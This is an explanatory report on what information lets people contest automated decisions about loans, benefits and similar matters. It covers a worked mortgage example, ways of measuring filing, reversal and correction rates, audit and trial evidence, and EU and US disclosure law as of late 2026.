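# What information lets people successfully contest an AI decision

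## What contesting an automated decision involves

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and schools use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that staff act on. Some of these systems apply a fixed rule, such as a limit on how much debt a borrower may carry. Others are machine learning models, which use patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. Both kinds of system lead to some wrong decisions. The affected person, meaning the person the decision is about, can often contest it by arguing that it is wrong and that the organisation should reverse it.

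How well a person can contest an automated decision depends partly on what the organisation tells them, which varies widely. Three measures would help show whether a disclosure works: the share of adverse decisions that people challenge (the filing rate), the share of challenges that change the decision (the reversal rate) and, most importantly, the share of wrong decisions that challenges correct (the correction rate). Most studies measure something else, such as whether people understood or trusted what they read.

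### One refused loan, step by step

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a mortgage applicant called Aisha. A bank's automated system rejects her application on the grounds that her debts are too high relative to her income. The rejection might result from a clerical error, a wrong formula or an out-of-date record.

The figures in this example are invented. Aisha earns $4,200 a month and pays $1,260 a month on her debts, which is 30% of her income. The bank refuses anyone above 40%. Somebody mistyped her income as $2,400 in the file, which raises the ratio to 52.5%. Applicants who meet the 40% limit also need a good enough score from a model trained on past loans, and we assume Aisha would get one.

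*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out the steps of such a challenge, based on public comments on Australia's AI ethics framework. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives an idealised version that also includes the organisation's reply. Aisha's challenge would go roughly as follows.

Aisha has to know that the bank has made a decision before she can contest it. She is waiting for an answer on her mortgage, but people don't always expect or receive one. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites the AI Now Institute, a research group that found US state governments giving people no notice of algorithmic decisions. The paper also describes a higher standard in Australian administrative law, which governs official decisions about individuals. Notice there comes with information on starting a review, and good practice is also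 to warn a person before an adverse decision so that she can respond. A warning that showed Aisha her recorded income would have resolved the matter early.

Next, Aisha needs to know that a system produced the result, and what the bank did with it. If she thinks a loan officer assessed her application, she will probably argue that she is a reliable borrower, and may not think to ask which figures went into a calculation. But knowing about the system could also discourage her from contesting the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that many people think technology is more objective than human judgement, and so may not suspect a mistake. If an officer made the final decision, she has that to examine too, because a person can misuse a sound prediction or compensate for a bad one. Huang and Grote set such cases aside as too complicated and analyse only full automation.

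Finding a ground for contesting the decision is the hard part. Aisha knows what she earns but not what income the bank has recorded for her. How much she must show depends on the stage. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard for starting a review from an overturn standard for reversing the decision. A payslip set beside the bank's record of her income meets the triggering standard. To overturn the refusal, somebody must also show that the correct figure changes the result, and for that Aisha needs either to know the 40% ceiling or to have her application rerun.

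To file a challenge, a person must know where to send it, by when and with what evidence. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and Lyons and colleagues report that 245 of them chose not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply. The survey relied on people's own accounts, so it cannot show how many of the 245 would have won. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied people seeking free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities, and they stress that supporting such applicants is open-ended work.

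Aisha should know who is reviewing her case and what that person may consider. In Australia, a merits review examines whether the decision was right on the facts, law and policy, while a judicial review examines only whether the process was lawful. The reviewer also needs the record, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats guaranteed access to it as a condition of any meaningful review. Running the same system on the same file would reproduce the refusal. The bank may also defend its decision. In Diakopoulos's loan example, it replies that a high debt ratio breaches its responsible-lending policy, which protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford. Aisha does not dispute that policy, and she does better if she can say so and keep the argument on her income.

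The last step is a new decision. A merits reviewer can make it, but a court on judicial review can only order the original decision-maker to do so. Aisha needs to know the result, whether the bank has corrected its file, and where she can go next if the answer is still no.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 cases and found organisations denying responsibility, withholding information and delaying. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their budgets under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, the state called its formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the system. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully complied. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases,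 so their sample leaves out routine ones, such as a mortgage decision that was corrected.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

Michael Veale, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, notes that a refused loan applicant cannot easily tell whether the lender entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time. Only the second problem concerns recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision in the future.

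*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by how each treats the fact the bank is trying to predict, which is whether the applicant would repay the loan. A person seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and changes her situation until she would, so that the fact and the decision change together. A person contesting the decision holds that she would have repaid all along and wants the bank to change its decision to match.

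Advice suited to recourse can therefore be useless or even harmful to Aisha. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved a monthly income of $3,150. She already earns $1,050 more than that, so she would notice that something was wrong. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that cutting her debt payments by $300 a month, to $960, would have been enough, since $960 is 40% of the $2,400 income on file. That advice would not alert her to the mistake, and she might spend her savings unnecessarily on paying down a loan while the wrong income stayed in the file. Huang and Grote argue more generally that nobody can ensure that the advice an applicant receives will expose the error. They think it much simpler for the bank to ask the applicant whether its record is correct.

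They also say that recourse assumes cooperation, with both sides accepting the decision as sound, whereas contesting is adversarial and an organisation may prefer that nobody find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues start from a friendlier case, where a bank wants to lend to people who will repay and so has its own reasons to listen, but they concede that many real settings are not like that.

Justification, in Huang and Grote's usage, concerns whether an organisation should be using the system at all, for everyone it covers. The evidence is the system's overall track record, its fairness across groups and the legitimacy of its purpose. Experts have to produce that evidence, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the organisation, while in contesting it lies with the affected person. A good answer on this score settles nothing for Aisha. A system that is right about 95% of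 applicants is wrong about the other 5%, and she may be one of them. (Diakopoulos uses "justification" for something smaller, the norm that an organisation cites in support of a single decision, such as the responsible-lending policy.)

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition of contesting in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. They point out that people may also want to challenge a system's goals, its data sources or the use of automation itself, and that information about the output alone is of little help with this. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, using a scenario in which a system for detecting illegal holiday lets had flagged them. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. The study recorded what people said they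 would need, and no one in it filed a real challenge. The narrow definition is still more useful for somebody drafting a notice, because it specifies what the information is for. But people also need a way to object to policy, so the table below includes such objections.

### Why explanation became the first demand

The idea that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision predates any good evidence for it. The public comments that Lyons and colleagues analysed show how people arrive at this idea. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on eight voluntary principles for AI, including one that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Of 116 published submissions, 65 mentioned contesting, appeals or redress. They came from technology companies, a bank, universities, public bodies and individuals.

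Some of the submissions treated contestability as a principle in its own right, others as a means to fairness or accountability. They agreed more about explanation: a person needs some explanation of a decision to judge whether to challenge it and on what grounds. Many added that opaque models and trade secrets make such explanations harder to get.

Most submissions also assumed that reviews of algorithmic decisions would resemble existing reviews of human ones. Under Australian administrative law, a person who can appeal may ask for a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. Someone used to that procedure would probably expect an explanation before an appeal. Yet the submissions said very little about what an explanation of an algorithm's decision should contain, and current technical explanations usually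 contain much less than a statement of reasons. Lyons and colleagues warn that relying on them would limit the grounds people can raise. An organisation could even word an explanation to discourage challenges.

The submissions are opinions, mostly from academics and companies, and few came from the people such systems affect most. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The experts also linked contesting a decision to explanation, and added that a description of how a system reached its result doesn't show whether the result was right. Neither group of researchers observed anyone winning a challenge.

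Taken literally, the precondition is also too strong. If Aisha sees the income recorded in her file, she can win without learning why the bank refused her. Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability in terms of "information" rather than "explanation", partly because an error may come from outside the model.

### Which disclosure reveals which ground

"Explanation" covers several things that an organisation can disclose separately. With Aisha's loan as the example:

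- The notice is the message that tells her of the decision and of any right to challenge it: the bank has refused the mortgage, and she may ask for a review.
- Input data are the facts about her that the system used, including the monthly income of $2,400.
- Main reasons are the few factors that the notice names as having counted most against her, here "debt too high relative to income".
- A counterfactual explanation states what different input data would have changed the output, such as debt payments $300 lower.
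- A what-if query lets her enter altered input data, for instance an income of $4,200, and see the system's new output.
- General logic is how the system treats all cases, including its rules, factors, weights and thresholds. The 40% ceiling belongs here.
- Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about one person among models that are equally accurate overall. The bank might report that of 100 such models, 60 would refuse Aisha and 40 would approve her, in which case at least 40 are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is.
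- An account of how the output fed the decision tells her whether the refusal followed automatically or a loan officer could depart from it.
- Filing instructions tell her how to challenge: send two payslips to this address within 30 days.

Freiesleben and colleagues use a bank loan to describe three ways a decision can fail by the bank's own standards. The bank approves a loan when p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the recorded data, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment from those data, and τ is the bank's threshold. The recorded data may differ from the true data. The estimate may differ from the chance that the true data warrant. Even if both are correct, the bank may lack overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system never considered and that would reverse the decision. A person can also object to the standards themselves, because the law forbids a factor or because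 the threshold is a bad policy, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave those objections to the literature on fairness. Huang and Grote mention a wrong formula, which adds another kind of failure, the misapplied rule.

The table matches each ground for contesting a decision to the disclosure that could reveal it. The matches are based on reasoning about how such decisions work. They don't show whether people who receive a disclosure go on to win, which is an empirical question.

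| Ground | How it might look in Aisha's case | Disclosure that could reveal it | What she must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Her file shows an income of $2,400 instead of $4,200 | Input data; main reasons can point to the item worth checking | Payslips, and a rerun or what-if query in which the right figure changes the output |
| Misapplied rule | Bank policy uses income before tax, but the software uses income after tax; or an officer skipped a required check | General logic together with input data; for the skipped check, how the output fed the decision | The correct calculation, or the procedure that the bank did not follow |
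| Faulty model | The model rates her a bad risk, while many equally accurate models do not | Predictive multiplicity; sometimes a counterfactual explanation or what-if query with an odd result | A reason to think that the model is wrong about her in particular |
| Facts never considered | For six years she has paid rent higher than the mortgage instalments | Input data, because the list shows what is missing; filing instructions that invite new evidence | The overruling evidence, and an argument for its weight |
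| Unlawful factor | The system would have approved a man with the same finances | A counterfactual explanation or what-if query about that factor; general logic, if it lists the factor | The legal rule against using it |
| Objectionable policy | The 40% ceiling shuts out people who manage well on tight budgets | General logic, with the bank's reasons for the policy | A competing norm, such as fair lending, and often allies |

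Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the model would not have rated him high-risk if he ate meat. This pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The disclosure helps him only if he already knows how diet, iron and his condition are related. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people decide what to ask of a system.

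A challenge to a single decision may also leave an unlawful system running, as happened with Australia's "robo-debt" scheme. Lyons and colleagues recount how the government matched welfare payments to tax returns for four years, raised debts automatically and pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. Some people had their debts overturned at the administrative appeals tribunal, but the government kept using the system. It did not concede that the scheme was unlawful or agree to refunds until after a class action. Many people who received a debt notice had never contested it.

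## How to measure whether challenges succeed

A count of successful appeals covers only the people who appealed. Even if the Australian tribunal had cancelled every robo-debt it reviewed, people who never appealed would still have owed the money. To judge a notice, an organisation also needs to know how many of the people who didn't appeal had a good case.

### The three rates

Suppose an organisation refuses N people, W of them wrongly and R of them rightly. Let f_W be the share of the wrongly refused who challenge the decision, and f_R the share of the rightly refused who do. Let v_W and v_R be the chances that a reviewer reverses a challenged decision of each kind. Then:

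- filing rate = (W × f_W + R × f_R) / N
- reversal rate = (W × f_W × v_W + R × f_R × v_R) / (W × f_W + R × f_R)
- correction rate = f_W × v_W

The correction rate depends only on whether wrongly refused people file and whether they then win. The reversal rate also depends on how many people file without a valid case and how often the reviewer rules in their favor.

Anyone counting wrong decisions first has to define "wrong". The bank's refusal of Aisha was right on its file but wrong on the facts. Accuracy on the file and accuracy on the facts can differ widely. In a US Medicare programme that reviews claims for home health care, the contractor's accuracy rating was 97.7% in a year when 51.6% of first-level appeals succeeded, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. Appeals most often succeed because providers send documents they left out the first time, according to the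 trade publication Home Health Line. An assessment of a notice should count decisions as wrong when they are wrong on the facts, because one purpose of a notice is to draw out facts that the organisation lacks.

Measuring success also requires a definition of "corrected." *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) points out that US workers who win an appeal over unemployment benefits are paid only for the weeks they kept claiming. Some stop claiming after the denial because nobody told them to continue, so they get little or nothing even if they win. A careful count would therefore record the payment as well as the ruling.

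### Why the reversal rate misleads

In this invented example, an organisation issues 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. When people appeal, the reviewer reverses 75% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. The organisation tries two notices.

| | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wrongly refused who appeal | 8% | 20% |
| Share of the rightly refused who appeal | 4% | 12% |
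| Appeals (wrong + right refusals) | 80 + 360 = 440 | 200 + 1,080 = 1,280 |
| Reversals (wrong + right refusals) | 60 + 18 = 78 | 150 + 54 = 204 |
| Filing rate | 4.4% | 12.8% |
| Reversal rate | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| Correction rate | 6% | 15% |

A manager who looked only at the reversal rate would keep notice A, although notice B corrects 90 more wrong refusals. B has the lower reversal rate because it raises filing three times among the rightly refused, but only two and a half times among the wrongly refused.

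Under notice B, the organisation must hear 840 more appeals, about nine for each extra correction, and 36 more people win appeals they should have lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a hearing costs and how a wrong refusal affects someone, and the three rates don't measure either. Even under notice B, 850 of the 1,000 wrong refusals stand.

The reviewer's strictness also affects the reversal rate. If notice A stays the same but a more lenient reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong refusals and 30% of the right ones, 180 of the 440 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is then 41%, but the correction rate rises only from 6% to 7.2%. A high reversal rate could therefore come from many wrong decisions, cautious appellants or a lenient reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 80.7% of appeals against private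 Medicare insurers wholly or partly succeeded in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials, so that high rate could also have any of these causes.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Medical Economics (2025) reports on a study of contested health insurance denials whose researchers thought some minority patients might contest only denials that were "unequivocally wrong". A group that does this will have a high reversal rate because its members don't contest doubtful denials, including some they would have gotten reversed. Filing rates can also differ widely between groups. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) found that in Dallas, 42.0% of owners of homes worth over $500,000 protested their property tax valuation, compared with 8.9% of owners of homes worth less than $100,000.

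### Five states that measured all three

Real figures for f_W and f_R are rare because someone has to investigate refusals that nobody challenged. Five US states did this for unemployment benefits in 1997 and 1998. Investigators drew random samples of denied claims, reviewed the agency's records, and then contacted claimants and employers to establish the facts (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001, *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*).

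They sampled three kinds of denial. In a monetary denial, the agency finds that the worker's recorded earnings in the qualifying period fall below a threshold, a test much like the bank's 40% ceiling. A separation denial concerns how the worker left the job, for instance by quitting without good cause. A nonseparation denial concerns something after that, such as the worker not being available for work. The rates in the last three rows below are calculated from Woodbury and Vroman's counts.

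| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials investigated | 901 | 1,006 | 1,004 |
| Share that were wrong | 16% | 8.7% | 15% |
| Appeals | 7 | 174 | 71 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 0 | 23 | 13 |
| Appeals no longer pending | – | 110 | 36 |
| Reversals | – | 39 | 11 |
| Reversals of wrong denials | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Filing rate | 0.8% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Reversal rate, leaving out pending appeals | – | 35% | 31% |
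| Correction rate | 0% | about 17% | about 3% |

The reversal rates for separation and nonseparation denials are close, at 35% and 31%, but the correction rates differ about fivefold. The counts behind these rates are small, but even if every pending appeal against a wrong denial had succeeded, the correction rates would be roughly 21% and 5%. Most of the gap arises because fewer than 9% of the people with a wrong nonseparation denial appealed. They may have had less reason to appeal, since Woodbury and Vroman's national estimates imply a loss of around $500 for each wrong nonseparation denial, compared with $1,600 or more for each wrong separation denial.

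The monetary column is the most discouraging, because about 144 of these workers should have passed the earnings test and none of them appealed. Agencies fixed nearly a third of the errors through their own checks, which lowered the share of wrong denials from 16% to 11.2%. An organisation evaluating its notice has to count such fixes separately from corrections that a challenge produced. The two can be hard to separate, though. O'Rourke notes that a worker who spots under-reported wages may cause the agency to recalculate, and a log of formal appeals would miss that.

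An earlier pilot, also in five states, had better results. The U.S. Department of Labor reported that 15% of separation denials in the pilot were wrong at first and 9% were still wrong after appeals, so appeals corrected about two-fifths of the errors.

The audits now run in every state. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets a yearly sample of 150 denials of each kind per state, and the investigators' form records whether the claimant appealed and the result. States therefore collect the data for all three rates every year. However, the department's "adjusted" error rate combines successful appeals with agencies' own fixes. For 2023, O'Rourke gives error rates of 11.26% for monetary, 11.05% for separation and 12.94% for nonseparation denials. Agencies had already resolved 13.10%, 2.20% and 10.45% of those errors, respectively.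 The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states instructions for finishing the 2025 samples.

Other programmes collect far less data. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the federal government does not require states to report how many denials private Medicaid plans issue or how appeals end. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate even a filing rate or a reversal rate.

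### Finding out which decisions were wrong

The most general method is to decide a random sample of cases again. The sample must include refusals that nobody challenged, and the reviewers should not know the original result or whether the person appealed. Hiding the result requires including approvals too, because reviewers who receive only refusals know the original result. The US audits are not blind, because investigators draw their samples from denials. The investigators also work for the same state agencies that issued those denials.

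Sampling only approvals would be worse. *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2000) reports that, in the same five states, 16% of monetary denials were wrong, while wholly mistaken payments made up 0.6% of monetary decisions in the claimant's favour. An agency that audited only its payments would have missed the wrongful denials and judged the earnings test nearly perfect.

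A second decision based on the same file will often repeat the first mistake, as it would in Aisha's case. Woodbury and Vroman could measure this because roughly 100 separation and nonseparation denials in each state went through both a desk review and a full investigation. They rescored the desk review in several ways to match the investigators' findings, and the best version caught 41% of the wrong denials. Often, only an interview with the claimant or a third party could reveal the errors it missed.

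So somebody has to ask the person, which is slow and doesn't always work. In the 2024 audits, investigators completed about 98% of the denial cases but had no claimant interview for 56% of monetary denials, 50% of separation denials and 41% of nonseparation denials. Woodbury and Vroman also say claimants might change their story. By the interview, they know which answer led to the denial.

Investigators also make mistakes, or at least disagree with tribunals. Of the 39 separation denials that claimants got reversed, investigators judged 24 to have been correct. The appeal bodies may have been lenient, or they may have heard evidence that the investigators did not; the counts don't show which. The two-notice example shows roughly how much such errors can distort the correction rate. Suppose the second reviewers recognise 90% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly label 5% of the right ones as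 wrong. They would then label 1,350 refusals as wrong, a third of which were right. If their mistakes are unrelated to who appeals or wins, notice A's correction rate appears to be about 4% instead of 6%, and notice B's about 10% instead of 15%. Notice B still ranks higher, but both rates are too low. Having two people decide each case independently, and reporting how often they differ, would at least indicate how large the problem is.

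When a decision rests on a prediction, an organisation can check the prediction against what later happens. This is harder for a bank that refused people as bad risks, because people without a loan have nothing to repay. The bank can look at whether those who borrowed elsewhere repaid, though they may have borrowed less or on different terms. Alternatively, it can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

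A single outcome proves little about whether a decision was right. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and refuses a group who each have an 80% chance. Four in five of them would have repaid a loan, even though every refusal was right by the bank's own standard. Later outcomes can show that a model underestimates a whole group, but they are poor evidence about which member of the group deserved to win an appeal, and no evidence about whether someone met a fixed rule when the decision was made.

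The third method makes some decisions wrong on purpose, in a simulation, so that researchers know which ones are wrong. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, propose such an experiment. They would train two systems on 480 past home loan applications, one constrained to approve men and women at equal rates and one that decides mostly by gender. Each participant would read about applicants refused by one of the two systems, chosen at random, with one of four styles of explanation, and a control group would get no explanation. A good explanation should make people rate the fair system as fairer and the unfair one as less fair, whereas an explanation that raises both ratings is merely persuasive.

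Their proposed outcome is perceived fairness, but the same design could record challenges. An experimenter would give each participant a short biography with payslips, plant a wrong income in half of the files, and record who appeals and on what grounds. Participants need the biography because a real applicant's main advantage is knowing her own life. The simulation can't reproduce the stakes, since participants have not lost a home. They also have time to read, and they may look harder for mistakes because they suspect that a study contains some. The planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Simulations are therefore better for comparing notices than for predicting how many people will appeal. An organisation can also measure v_W and v_R directly by giving its reviewers invented appeals with known answers.

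### Setting up a trial of a notice

Suppose Aisha's bank wants to know whether it should show refused applicants the income in their file. When the bank refuses an applicant, a computer randomly assigns them either the old notice or a new one that shows the income. Joint applicants, and people who share an adviser, should get the same version, or they will compare letters and see both. The bank then counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who never opened the letter. Otherwise it would be comparing people who read their post with people who don't.

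For each mortgage refusal, the bank records whether the applicant complained by any route, the ground and evidence for the complaint, its result, and whether the applicant actually got the mortgage. The bank must follow each case to the end. When the five-state pilot stopped collecting data, 64 of the 174 separation appeals were still pending.

The staff who hear the appeals should not know which notice each applicant received. This is hard to ensure because applicants quote from their letters, but a clerk can remove the notice and any copied wording while leaving the evidence in. Cases from both groups should go into one queue so that the same reviewers handle both. The trial will not show how reviewers behave once everyone gets the new notice. If appeals nearly triple, as they do under notice B, hurried staff may become stricter or slower.

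The bank next needs separate results for right and wrong refusals. An independent panel, which also does not know who received which notice, checks whether the original refusal was wrong in every case that was reversed. It also re-decides a random sample of all refusals. Investigators would ideally wait until after the appeal deadline to interview applicants, since a call from them may prompt somebody to appeal. But waiting leaves wrong refusals in place for longer, so the deadline should be short and the bank should correct every error the panel finds.

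Because the bank assigns the notices at random, the two groups will contain about the same share of wrong refusals. The bank can therefore compare corrected decisions as a percentage of all refusals, which is 0.6% under notice A and 1.5% under notice B. The correction rate, meaning the share of wrong refusals that are corrected, is then two and a half times as high under B, whatever the number of wrong refusals. The bank needs the panel's random sample only to estimate the actual correction rate under each notice. If the panel re-decides 1,000 refusals and finds 100 wrong, the true share of wrong refusals is probably between 8% and 12%, so notice A's correction rate is probably between 5% and 7.5%.

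### How many refusals a trial needs

Statisticians usually plan a trial to have 80% power at a 5% significance level. That means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of refusals corrected under the two notices, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

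Detecting a rise in the share of refusals corrected from 0.6% to 1.5% takes about 2,000 refusals per group, in which the bank would expect 12 corrections under the old notice and 30 under the new one. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed, so small improvements take very large trials to detect. A lender that refuses 5,000 people a year could enrol enough applicants for the first trial in ten months, but would need 17 years for the second.

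Comparing results by group requires a large enough sample of each group. If a fifth of the applicants belong to a minority, a trial with 2,000 refusals per arm has only 400 from that minority in each, and they would produce about two corrections in one arm and six in the other. To detect the same improvement for that minority, the bank needs about 2,000 refused minority applicants per arm. A smaller trial can still report filing rates by group, since filing is much more common than correction.

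### The trials that exist

Very few published trials of denial notices, in any field, record whether people won their challenges. Research on notices more often measures only whether people understand them. For example, the U.S. Department of Labor's guidance to states on plain-language notices includes a video of a research participant trying to interpret Rhode Island's denial notice. Watching someone read a notice can reveal a confusing sentence, but it doesn't show whether a clearer one would get a wrong denial reversed.

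The Social Security Administration denied about 1.5 million applications for disability insurance in 2017, enough for a trial to detect even small effects. It ran a randomised trial with the government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) on people denied disability benefits in early 2016. OES's *Communicating Employment Supports to Denied Disability Insurance Applicants* describes a sample of 57,223 people denied at the first stage, 17,864 denied on reconsideration and 12,357 denied by a judge. The agency sent an extra letter to a randomly chosen part of each group within 30 days of the denial and used its own records to see who appealed.

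The letter was about help with finding work, and its designers expected it to reduce appeals. It made no detectable difference at the first two stages, but it raised appeals by 2.3 percentage points among people whom a judge had turned down. OES suggests that it may have reminded people of the deadline or led them to think they needed more support. The trial measured appeals filed, not their results, so it doesn't show whether the extra appellants had good cases.

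The only randomised evidence on whether people win their challenges seems to come from property tax protests in Dallas. Nathan and colleagues used official records and counted a protest as successful when the appraisal district lowered its valuation, so they measured a reversal rate.

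## What the law entitles people to be told

Legislators and courts have decided much of what organisations must disclose without waiting for trials of how well notices work. In the European Union, a person who is refused is entitled to a good deal of information but usually has to ask for it. In the United States, a refused borrower is entitled to reasons but has no general right to see the lender's file. This section describes the law as of early December 2026, when some of the newest laws are days old and others are about to take effect.

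### Which decisions the rights cover

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

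The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) made it harder for a bank to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by saying that it only consulted a score and then decided for itself. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The clients couldn't have explained the score either, because they didn't have those details. The Court held that producing the score was itself the automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling sets no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score, so it is less clear whether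 it covers scores that loan officers often override.

Newer EU laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part:

- Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most systems for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 sits in a different chapter, with a start date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk. A refused applicant could argue that she can use it now, and a bank could argue that she must wait.
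- The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so it would not help Aisha.
- The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The Omnibus on AI left the GDPR and both directives as they were.

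In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to credit refusals whether a model or a loan officer made them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a lender, employer or landlord relied on a report from a credit bureau or similar agency. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further, covering lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision made on or after 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

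### Explaining how the system reached its result

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union mainly had to decide how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

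An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the bands within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor an account of every step is enough, and an organisation can't refuse because its system is too complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the information the company sent her did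 not fit the result she got. If the Austrian court confirms the mismatch, the company has to explain it.

The Court also said that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation for profiling of this kind, though it did not require one. If Aisha lived in the EU, her bank might therefore satisfy Article 15(1)(h) with the statement about lower debt payments, which would not alert her to the mistyped income. To find the mistake, she would need to rely on the opening words of Article 15, which give access to the data themselves. The Court held that the right to check one's data comes from those words.

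The two directives are more specific about the logic of automated systems. A consumer who is refused a loan after automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. A platform must tell its workers, without being asked, the main parameters of its automated systems and their relative importance.

### Seeing the data

Under the GDPR, an organisation must give a person a copy of her data on request, normally free and within a month. This right applies whether or not the decision was automated. Aisha should be able to get the $2,400 figure with a single letter, and she could then demand a correction. But if the bank allows 30 days for an appeal, the deadline might pass before the reply arrives.

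US federal law gives her less. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell them that they can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors behind it. An employer must give an applicant the report before rejecting them. None of this would help Aisha, because the error is in the bank's own file. A mortgage applicant is entitled to a free copy of any appraisal of the home, but has no similar right to see what the bank recorded as their income.

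Colorado's statute falls between the two. Someone who is refused can ask for the types, categories and sources of the personal data used, and for instructions on how to request the data and correct mistakes. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* why categories are of little use. A job applicant who learns that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that her file shows four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

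### Getting the reasons

US credit law is strongest on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't merely cite its internal policy or say that she missed the qualifying score. But the regulation's official commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Aisha's notice could simply read "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form, which would direct her to the right part of the file but omit the figure she needs.

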